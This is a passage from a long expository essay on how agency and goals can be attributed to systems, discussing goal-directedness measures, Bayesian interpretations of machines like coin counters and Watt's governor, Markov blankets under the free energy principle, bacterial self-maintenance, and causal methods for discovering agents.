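Prediction may be a better standard than compression for systems that behave partly at random. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett's test applies to a single record, but we often want a model of all the records a system might produce. Nobody can compress a list of 900 coin tosses, though "toss a coin" is a complete model of how such lists arise. Similarly, "it moves at random" is the best theory of the random triangle, even though this theory doesn't shorten the list of the triangle's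 moves.

Neither standard gives a clear answer about the thermostat, because its two descriptions are so close in length that a change of language could change which one is shorter. The standards also can't distinguish between two goals that are equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use predictive gain to measure how goal-directed a system is. They start with a goal and model how an agent with that goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. For a single choice, this gives the Boltzmann model we used for Omar. They then pick the level of competence whose model best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better that model predicts than random guessing does.

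Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is then an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse does is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because a lower level of competence offsets it.

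A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding cheese so reliably is no accident either, and they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Without negative scores, the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is reliably wrong about how to get it, which is the problem we had with the reversed Omar.

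They avoid McGregor and colleagues' result by restricting what a goal can be about. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. But if a goal can depend only on where the triangle is, circling through four cells doesn't get the highest score. For any such goal, some pair of neighbouring cells on the circle is worth at least as much on average as all four, so over time the triangle could do at least as well by going back and forth between those two.

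The score therefore depends on which variables the observer chooses. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. If we record only that the mouse ends up in the black hole, its choices make no difference and the score is zero. If we also record which side it came from, a mouse that always goes left gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may mean only that we didn't think of the right variable, and they treat the score as a measure of how much evidence the chosen variables provide.

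One test of the measure used agents crossing a grid beside a cliff. Each agent followed an optimal policy for reaching a target area of varying size. Agents with larger targets scored lower for the goal they actually had, because more policies would have done well by chance. When a neural network searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest part of the target, so a goal limited to that part predicted their behaviour better than the real one. The best-fitting goal can therefore be narrower than the goal an agent was built to pursue.

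The measure also has trouble separating means from ends. If the mouse can get the cheese only by reaching a certain square, and nothing else about its route matters, it scores at least as high for wanting to reach the square as for wanting the cheese. This leaves open what the agent ultimately wants, but it can be convenient, since an agent with plans for next week will already look goal-directed about tomorrow.

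Rajcic and Søgaard add that such measures treat everything around the mouse as fixed. When two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. We would have to model what each mouse thinks the other thinks, and the calculation soon becomes too long to carry out.

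In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score policies using a distribution of goals instead of a particular one. Suppose one person picks a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it, while another picks a policy at random. A policy's score is how many times more likely the first person is to pick it than the second. This also gets around the theorem, because being the best policy for one contrived reward function adds very little to the score.

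Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate the score in 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, since policies that pursue rewards tend to keep moving. This is sensible on average, but an agent whose only goal was to guard something would get a low score. The score also depends on how we pick the reward functions. Xu and Rivera offer two ways, one of which gives a reward in only a few places so that agents have to plan further ahead.

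In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door was in the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who assumes that the model's only goal is to reach the square has to count those moves as mistakes, but one who adds the goal of collecting keys can count them as the pursuit of that second goal, much as the observer of the triangle could allow it to switch balloons. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

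A model may also make a wrong move because it can't do better. Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore measure a model's abilities, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with them. Arghal and colleagues instead decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with mistaken beliefs about where things were, but the evidence is modest. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map.

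## A coin counter and a steam-engine governor

Most of the tests for goals in the last section used only outward behaviour, but Arghal and colleagues also decoded a map of the grid from a language model's internal activity and treated it as what the model believed. Successful decoding shows that the activity carries information about the grid. But a tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, and few people would say that the tree has beliefs about rain. One difference might be that beliefs change sensibly when new evidence arrives. Two of the people who proved the theorem about the circling triangle helped turn this idea into a definition.

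### Heads minus tails

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that has internal states, receives inputs, and follows a rule for how each input changes its state. To attribute beliefs to the machine, we choose two things. One is an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over something hidden outside the machine. The other is a model φ, which gives the probability of each input for each way the hidden thing might be. Suppose the machine is in state *y*, receives input *s* and moves to state *y*′. If the hidden thing doesn't change over time, the interpretation is consistent when

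ψ(*h* | *y*′) = ψ(*h* | *y*) φ(*s* | *h*) / Σ ψ(*h*′ | *y*) φ(*s* | *h*′),

where the sum runs over every possibility *h*′. This is Bayes' rule. The belief we assign to the new state has to be the one that a perfect reasoner would reach from the old belief after learning the input. If the hidden thing does change, the model must also describe how, and the new belief must take that into account.

Their simplest example is a device that tracks coin tosses by storing a single number, heads minus tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 3/4 of the time or one that lands heads 1/4 of the time. A stored value of 0 means the coins are equally likely. A head is three times as likely from the first coin as from the second, so each head should multiply the odds on the first coin by 3, and each tail should divide them by 3. A difference of 3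 therefore means odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 in favor of the first coin. It doesn't matter whether the tosses were three heads or ten heads and seven tails, because the extra heads and tails cancel out.

We can also interpret the device as deciding whether a coin lands heads 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. Each head then doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so a difference of 3 means odds of 8 to 1.

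| Heads minus tails | Odds if the coins are 2/3 and 1/3 | Odds if the coins are 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

Both interpretations are consistent, but they attribute different beliefs to the device. At 3, it expects heads on the next toss with a probability of about 63% under the first interpretation and 73% under the second. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's workings can't determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something outside the machine could, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

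Consistency still rules out many interpretations. Suppose we interpret the device as deciding between the 3/4 coin and a fair one. A head should multiply the odds by 1.5 and a tail should halve them, so a head followed by a tail should leave the odds at 0.75 of what they were. But the device is back at its starting number, so that number would have to stand for two different beliefs. Two different coins work only if one's probability of heads equals the other's probability of tails.

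A device that stores heads and tails separately has more interpretations. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a single coin, which might be anything from 0 to 1. If both counts start at 1, then after three heads they are 4 and 1, and the estimated probability of heads is 4/5. After ten heads and seven tails they are 11 and 8, and the estimate is 11/19, or about 58%. The simpler device can't be interpreted as having these two different beliefs, because it is in the same state both times. But every interpretation of the simpler device also works for this one, because we can subtract one count from the other.

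### Noise, copies and false beliefs

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states stand for the same belief and no input is evidence of anything. For some machines, this is the only interpretation. If noise could take the coin counter from any number to any other, whatever the toss, it might show 4 or −7 after a head. Bayes' rule gives only one updated belief for a given starting belief and toss, so 4, −7 and every other number would have to stand for the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that the trivial interpretation is the only one for any machine with separate, countable states if every state can follow every other on every input.

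These jumps matter if they are possible at all, however improbable. This is awkward for real devices, because heat could presumably flip any digit in an electronic counter. Even a counter that went wrong once in a billion years could then have only trivial beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar definitions exist for approximate reasoning, but someone would have to choose how much error such a definition allows.

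For machines without noise, the definition has the opposite problem. We can imagine a second turnstile that receives the same coins and pushes as the earlier one. We can then interpret the first turnstile's "locked" and "unlocked" states as certainty that the second is locked or unlocked, respectively. A coin unlocks both and a push locks both, so the interpretation is consistent. We can do the same for any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. As in Newman's objection to Russell, the match is guaranteed because we made the hidden world by copying the machine.

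The second turnstile doesn't have to exist. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine's internal workings, so the machine's beliefs can be consistent but false. Suppose someone feeds the coin counter heads and tails in strict alternation. It goes 0, 1, 0, 1, and on either interpretation its beliefs keep wavering between two coins and never include the pattern, because both interpretations treat the tosses as independent. Allowing for false beliefs is a strength of the definition, since a theory of belief has to allow for mistakes. A device that reasons correctly in one environment may reason just as correctly to false conclusions in another.

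### Machines paired with problems

A machine that only updates beliefs isn't an agent, because it has no goal and takes no actions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds both. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem of choosing actions without seeing the full situation. It specifies the possible hidden states, how actions change them, what observations they produce, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP that it solves. To solve it, the machine's states must have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden states, and its output in each state must be the best action given that belief. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes them.

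Suppose we add a lamp to the coin counter that lights up whenever the difference is 3 or more. Before each toss, a lit lamp counts as a bet that the coin favours heads, and an unlit lamp counts as no bet. A correct bet wins £1. What a wrong bet costs depends on which coins we say the counter is deciding between:

- If the coins are 2/3 and 1/3, the odds are 4 to 1 at a difference of 2 and 8 to 1 at 3. Waiting until 3 is best if a wrong bet costs £6.
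- If the coins are 3/4 and 1/4, the odds are 9 to 1 at 2 and 27 to 1 at 3. Waiting until 3 is best if a wrong bet costs £20.

The lamp is therefore consistent with either an agent with weaker beliefs and less to lose or one with stronger beliefs and more to lose. Nadia's choices also left open how much to attribute to what she expected and how much to what she cared about, but we could hope to settle that by learning more about her, such as whether rain surprised her. We can't settle the counter's case by learning more about its workings, because we already know everything that happens inside it.

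Pairing machines with problems also makes the turnstile an agent. We keep the imaginary second turnstile and set the reward to 1 if the gate is open exactly when the second turnstile is unlocked, and to 0 otherwise. The real turnstile then acts perfectly on its beliefs. For any other machine without noise, we can likewise reward whatever output it gives in each state. This is the perfect pursuer again, with beliefs added. Looking inside the machine therefore doesn't remove the trivial goals we get from looking only at behaviour.

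Biehl and Virgo describe their definition as one example of the kind of answer they are looking for, and don't claim to have defined agency in general. They chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism, and they take the boundary of the machine as given. They point out that under their definition, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the hidden states, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

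### The governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in 1995 to argue that control doesn't require representation. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. Van Gelder thought that differential equations explain this better than talk of computation does, and that the same might be true of minds.

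One could reply that the angle of the arms represents the speed, since each speed has its own angle. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist this mainly because the parts of the governor act on each other by force. The arms push the valve instead of sending it information. But this can't be all that distinguishes the governor from an electronic computer, because the computer's parts also act on one another physically.

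Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that one can describe the governor as performing inference. They started from the standard equation for small disturbances. If θ is the angle of the arms and θ₀ is the angle at which the engine runs steadily, the engine's speed ω changes at the rate

dω/dt = −(*k*/*I*) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀),

where *I* measures how hard the flywheel is to speed up and *k* measures how strongly the arms affect the engine. They then derived the same equation from a supposed set of beliefs:

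1. Treat θ as the governor's observation of a hidden state *x*, with some noise.
2. Suppose the governor believes that *x* returns to θ₀ at a rate α, again with some noise.
3. Write μ for its estimate of *x* and μ′ for its estimate of how fast *x* is changing. Its total error is then ½[*p*(θ − μ)² + *q*(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))²], plus a constant. The weights *p* and *q* are larger when the corresponding noise is smaller.
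4. Let the estimate and the governor's action both change in whatever direction reduces this error.
5. Assume that α is very large. The estimate then settles at θ₀ almost at once, and only the action is left to reduce the error.
6. Set *p* equal to *k*/*I*, and let the effect of the action on the angle be sin θ₀. The action then changes at the rate −(*k*/*I*) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀), exactly as the engine's speed does.

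The last two steps make the match less impressive. The assumption in step 5 fixes the governor's estimate at θ₀ whatever the arms are doing, so its observations never change that estimate. The values in step 6 are the ones that turn one equation into the other.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude from their derivation that the beliefs are a tool for whoever is describing the governor, and that looking for them inside it would be a category mistake. Nothing in the governor corresponds to the noise in steps 1 and 2. They also note that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent, acting to control its observations of the governor. They think almost any system can be described this way, so the fact that a brain can be explains little about how it works.

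Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its engine because its state tracks the engine's. A brain may have a model, which it could use to imagine things that aren't happening. Seth and colleagues suggest that saying a system has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. The governor fails this test for now, because describing it as performing inference leads to the same equation that engineers already used.

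### Regulators as models

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Control theorists later proved more precise results of this kind, known as the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects one version of the principle to interpretation maps.

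In this version, one system models another if we can group the second system's states so that each group corresponds to one state of the first, and the two always move in step. Suppose a harbour gate should open only when the water is still. The tide goes through four stages: high, falling, low and rising. A timer with two states, "open" and "shut", switches whenever the stage changes. "Open" corresponds to high or low tide, and "shut" to falling or rising tide. The timer therefore models the tide, although it doesn't distinguish high tide from low.

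Baltieri and colleagues reverse this. When the timer is in "open", we can say it believes the tide is high or low. When it switches to "shut", we can say it believes the tide is falling or rising, which is what should follow from the earlier belief. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities, but they satisfy a version of the coin counter's consistency condition. Every model in the control theorists' sense therefore gives a consistent set of beliefs.

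These beliefs are very simple. They never overlap, because each stage of the tide belongs to only one group, whereas the coin counter always gives both coins some probability. The timer also never senses the water, so no observation affects its beliefs. This is because the principle assumes that once a controller has reached its target, it runs without responding to what it controls. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many controllers violate this assumption because they have to keep correcting for noise. A governor on an engine with a constantly changing load would presumably be one of them.

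To show that the controller models its environment specifically, and not just the whole system that includes the controller, the proof must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. The principle is therefore weaker than Conant and Ashby's slogan suggests. The model it establishes is also a relation that an outside observer can state, and need not be a separate mechanism inside the controller.

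### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made a much broader claim, the free energy principle. Roughly, it states that if something stays distinct from its surroundings over time, we can describe its internal states as inferring what is outside. They do this by minimising a quantity called variational free energy, which for the governor was the total error in step 3. In general it is

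*F* = E[−ln *p*(outside, senses)] − H.

The first term is the improbability, under the system's model, of outside states together with what the system senses, averaged over its belief about those states. H is the entropy of the belief, which is higher when the belief is more spread out. A low *F* therefore requires a belief that fits the evidence and is no more definite than it needs to be. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that *F* is not the free energy of statistical mechanics, because its entropy is that of a belief about the outside.

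To say what is inside and what is outside, Friston uses Markov blankets, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning with probabilities. A set of variables *b* is a blanket between *s* and *z* if

*p*(*s*, *z* | *b*) = *p*(*s* | *b*) *p*(*z* | *b*).

In other words, once we know *b*, learning *z* tells us nothing more about *s*. In an unheated shed, for example, the weather warms the wall and the wall warms the air inside. Suppose that when the wall is at 20°C, the air outside is above 24°C half the time and the air inside is above 18°C half the time. If the wall's temperature is a blanket, both are true a quarter of the time that the wall is at 20°C. In an animal, the blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world.

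The blanket also provides an interpretation map. In one version of the theory, described by Virgo and colleagues, the map pairs the average state inside with the average state outside for each state of the blanket. If a wall at 20°C goes with an average of 18°C inside and 24°C outside, then air at 18°C in the shed stands for a belief centred on 24°C outside. The map comes from how the system and its surroundings behave in the long run, so the model behind the belief can't differ from the real environment, whereas the coin counter's model can. Virgo and colleagues prefer to keep the model and the environment separate. The standard is also very generous, because it would count the air in a shed as having beliefs about the temperature outside.

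### Statistical blankets and physical boundaries

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle mixes up what they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that helps a researcher decide which variables to consider. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary, such as a cell's membrane. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't establish that a Friston blanket exists, because a different choice of variables could put the blanket somewhere else. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) similarly locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

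The weather affects the air inside the shed only through the wall, yet the wall's current temperature needn't be a Markov blanket. The air inside takes time to warm up, so its temperature depends on how warm the wall has been over the past few hours. Suppose the wall is at 20°C. If it is 30°C outside, the wall has probably been warming up, so it was cooler earlier, and the air inside is probably cooler than it would be if it were 10°C outside. The outside temperature is therefore still informative about the air inside after we know the wall's current temperature.

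Miguel Aguilera and colleagues raised doubts of this kind in 2021 about systems that are out of equilibrium, as all living things are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces the problem to the origin of the idea. Pearl developed it for networks without loops, where a simple rule identifies the blanket from the connections alone. Early work on the free energy principle assumed that a lack of direct connections between inside and outside would likewise produce a blanket. The 2022 paper finds that blankets are hard to obtain in two standard models out of equilibrium. A system can also meet the statistical condition for a blanket when its inside and outside are directly connected. Virgo and colleagues note that a later version of the theory requires only the statistical condition and allows the inside and outside to affect each other directly.

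In defence of the principle, *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for systems that change randomly over time. It adds that one can use the principle for modelling without taking blankets to be real boundaries. This answers the charge of confusion but concedes the point about boundaries. Seth and colleagues, who also defend the principle, think there is a continuum between treating a blanket as a modelling tool and treating it as a real boundary. A researcher can start with the tool and add details, such as how a cell produces its own membrane, until the model describes a real boundary. But then the evidence that the boundary is real seems to come mostly from the added biology.

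*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) answers the technical objection by arguing that blankets are rare in small systems like the ones the critics studied, but that essentially all large systems have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies to Raja and colleagues, who had argued that the principle can't cover everything because some interesting systems have no blanket. It cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The proof uses "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. The paper suggests that soft blankets may work even for a candle flame, whose material and boundary change constantly.

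This reply preserves the principle's generality, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one doesn't distinguish an animal from a candle flame or a shed. This is close to a triviality result, and the theory's own defenders proved it. A soft blanket also raises the question of how much influence can pass through it before it no longer counts as a blanket. *On Bayesian Mechanics* notes that one can measure how far a system departs from a perfect blanket, but that measurement doesn't set the threshold. The same paper describes the "things" that the principle covers as defined by stipulation in terms of blankets. If so, the principle can't also be evidence that those things have real boundaries.

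More recent work considers a blanket's history instead of its state at one moment. This helps with the shed, because the wall's whole history does screen the air inside from the weather. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) classifies objects by the statistics of their blankets' histories, so two objects are of the same type if their blankets behave alike, whatever is inside them. The paper acknowledges that this makes an object's type depend on its environment. In a summer when the temperature never falls below 20°C, a working thermostat and a broken one would be of the same type, since neither ever turns the heating on.

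## A bacterium and a mouse

A shed can have a Markov blanket as easily as an animal can, so we can't find agents just by looking for statistical boundaries. But living things also make their own boundaries. A bacterium uses food to build its membrane and the machinery inside it, and the membrane keeps the machinery from drifting apart. Without food, both break down. The strongest case that agents exist in nature starts with this self-maintenance, because things can apparently go well or badly for a bacterium whether or not anybody interprets it.

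The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming in a straight line, tumbling until it faces a random new direction, and swimming again. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the source. It responds only to whether the concentration is rising, and can't detect where the source is or even that it is moving through space.

### Staying alive as a standard

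In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for being an agent:

1. The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the line.
2. The system, and not its surroundings, adjusts how the two interact.
3. It does so according to a standard that comes from its own organisation.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| | Marks itself off | Adjusts the interaction | Meets its own standard | Agent |
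|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell that sugar seeps into | yes | no | yes | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The kitten needs warmth, but its mother provides it. The person's own body produces the tremor, which doesn't serve any standard of theirs.

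The second condition is the hardest to state. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. Someone who dives off a cliff does this by jumping, even though gravity causes the rest of the movement. The condition doesn't require an agent to supply the energy for its actions, because the wind supplies most of the energy for a gliding bird. Nor does it rely on statistical influence, because a diver moves in much the same way as someone who falls off the cliff, apart from a split second at the edge.

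For the first condition, they look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. The bacterium's membrane and metabolism belong to such a network. The sugar outside doesn't, because it would still be there without the bacterium. The same network provides the standard, since some conditions keep it going and others destroy it. A bacterium can fail to meet this standard by not finding food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

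They also argue that the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can't always come from an observer. An observer is an agent too, so if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need a second observer, and so on without end.

A thermostat fails these conditions because it doesn't maintain itself, and a cold room does it no harm. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave a different reason for excluding it. Inside a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, but it controls the heating only because an engineer wired it that way. Dretske thought that a system acts for a purpose only if its internal states control its behaviour because of what they mean to the system itself. Learning can bring this about. If a bird vomits after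 eating a foul butterfly and then avoids butterflies that look the same, its own experience explains why the sight of one now makes it turn away.

Dretske denied that plants act in this sense, because natural selection set up their responses, just as the engineer set up the thermostat's. *E. coli* also inherits its response to sugar, so by this reasoning it isn't an agent either. Two of the best-known arguments for agents in nature therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the bacterium.

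### Why survival should be a standard

That a bacterium will die unless it finds sugar doesn't imply that it ought to find sugar. A candle flame melts wax, the wax feeds the flame, and neither process would continue without the other. The flame seems to be a self-maintaining network with its own conditions for survival, but it would be odd to say that it has failed when it goes out. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the flame isn't an agent because it does nothing to adjust its surroundings. But this reply concerns only their second condition, and the flame would still have a standard it could fail to meet.

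They could also use "standard" in a weaker sense, to mean the conditions under which a system lasts. Those conditions are facts about the system, and they distinguish some outcomes from others without anyone's help, which a reward function that gives zero to everything doesn't do. But this leaves open why lasting should be the goal. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging is a mistake if the standard is the bee's survival, though it can be a success if the standard is the colony's. The bee and the colony both maintain themselves, so the theory needs a way to decide whether the sting counts as the bee's act or the colony's.

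A similar problem arises within one person. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to metabolism, and suggest that behaviour may also serve to maintain habits. Each cigarette Omar smokes after a meal plausibly helps to maintain his habit while it harms his body. Self-maintenance then gives two standards, one for his habit and one for his body, and we still don't know which one to use to work out what he wants.

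Drawing the boundary also involves some choice. A beaver depends on its dam, and the dam depends on the beaver's repairs, so the rule about networks may make the dam part of the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether such features of the environment belong to the agent. They also admit that the modeller can often choose whether to describe a change as an adjustment of the interaction or as one more variable within it.

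More recent theories draw the distinctions differently. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) separates maintaining oneself from having goals, and both from agency, which also requires a system to anticipate what is coming and adjust to it. Researchers would then test for agency by experiment at a stated scale instead of giving a single yes or no answer. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) bases its account on hierarchical structures and control instead.

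James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who criticize such theories, have accused their supporters of claiming that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain agency. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball replies that this accusation is broad, but agrees that such a claim would need strong evidence. The case for the bacterium's agency doesn't depend on that claim, because a bacterium still keeps itself going even though ordinary chemistry can explain how. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* goes further and proposes that agents follow additional laws of their own, which appear only when we describe the agents coarsely.

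### A mouse on slippery ice

Another approach, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines agents as systems whose policy would change if their actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that charges the most profitable price is an agent, because it would adjust it if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to prices.

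Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

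If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. We can now change the ice, the cheese or both:

| Ends up where it meant to go | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | right |

In an ordinary causal graph of this situation, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a variable for the rule that governs each of these three variables: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the probability of the cheese being in each place. Experimenters can change a rule for many trials in a row, which gives the mouse time to learn. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has finished learning, is a different kind of intervention because the mouse has no chance to adapt.

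The algorithm then finds the mouse's decision and its goal from experiments:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair yields the arrows. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the cheese odds, so each has an arrow to the policy.
2. Test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. Fix things so that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means.
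3. Test whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. Fix things so that its choice no longer affects its position. It stops adapting to the cheese odds, as it should if it was adapting in order to get cheese.
4. The arrow from the cheese odds to the policy passes both tests. Label the choice as a decision, the cheese as its utility, and the position as neither.

In the first graph, the arrows lead from the choice to the cheese. The goal appears as an arrow in the opposite direction, from the rule for the cheese to the rule for the choice.

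This test works well on cases that caused trouble earlier. We could interpret the circling triangle as an agent by imagining a world in which stopping would be fatal, but this test requires us to change the triangle's actual world. If the triangle circles whatever we do, it makes no decisions. The test also separates means from ends, which was difficult with MacDermott and colleagues' measure. And it works for a single choice between left and right, where a compression test fails because a description as brief as "goes right" can't be shortened.

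Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Agents always choose the best policy after any change to the rules, and they don't switch between equally good policies for no reason. Only decisions respond to other rules in the way that step 4 requires. Experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Finally, each agent's decisions must be able to affect its own goals, and separate agents can't share a goal. If a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the algorithm labels them as one agent.

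The proof therefore assumes a system that already contains agents and shows that experiments can locate them. It doesn't show that every system that responds in this way is an agent; that is a matter of definition. The experiments also need a way to let the system learn of each change. We can tell a person that the cheese has moved, and a mouse can learn it from repeated trials. But if an unfamiliar system doesn't adapt, it may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change.

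### The maker and the thing made

If someone replaces the heater in a room with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They think most systems trained by reinforcement learning are also agents only when combined with their training process. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy usually doesn't change after training ends. Biehl and Virgo look only at how a machine works now, not at how it came about, so the two approaches can disagree about the same device.

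In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't feed on. If sugar became poisonous, an individual bacterium might well keep swimming towards it, while natural selection gradually favoured mutants that stayed away. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent would then be the bacterium together with its evolution. But a bacterium whose swimming depended on the state of its metabolism could turn back within its own lifetime. Barandiaran and colleagues have this kind of bacterium in mind. A training run passes Kenton and colleagues' test but fails Barandiaran and colleagues', because nothing in it has to keep itself going.

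The choice of variables also affects the answer. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, from which someone builds a thermometer that gives correct or incorrect readings. Three modellers include different parts of this story:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
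| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Each answer is reasonable, because each model describes the same events with something left out.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another called the actor picks an action using those predictions. A detailed model contains two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. A coarser model contains one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as correct, but reject a third in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

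### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from results like these. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but count having a goal and adapting to pursue it separately, which makes four. They argue that we can't check any of the four without first making an arbitrary choice.

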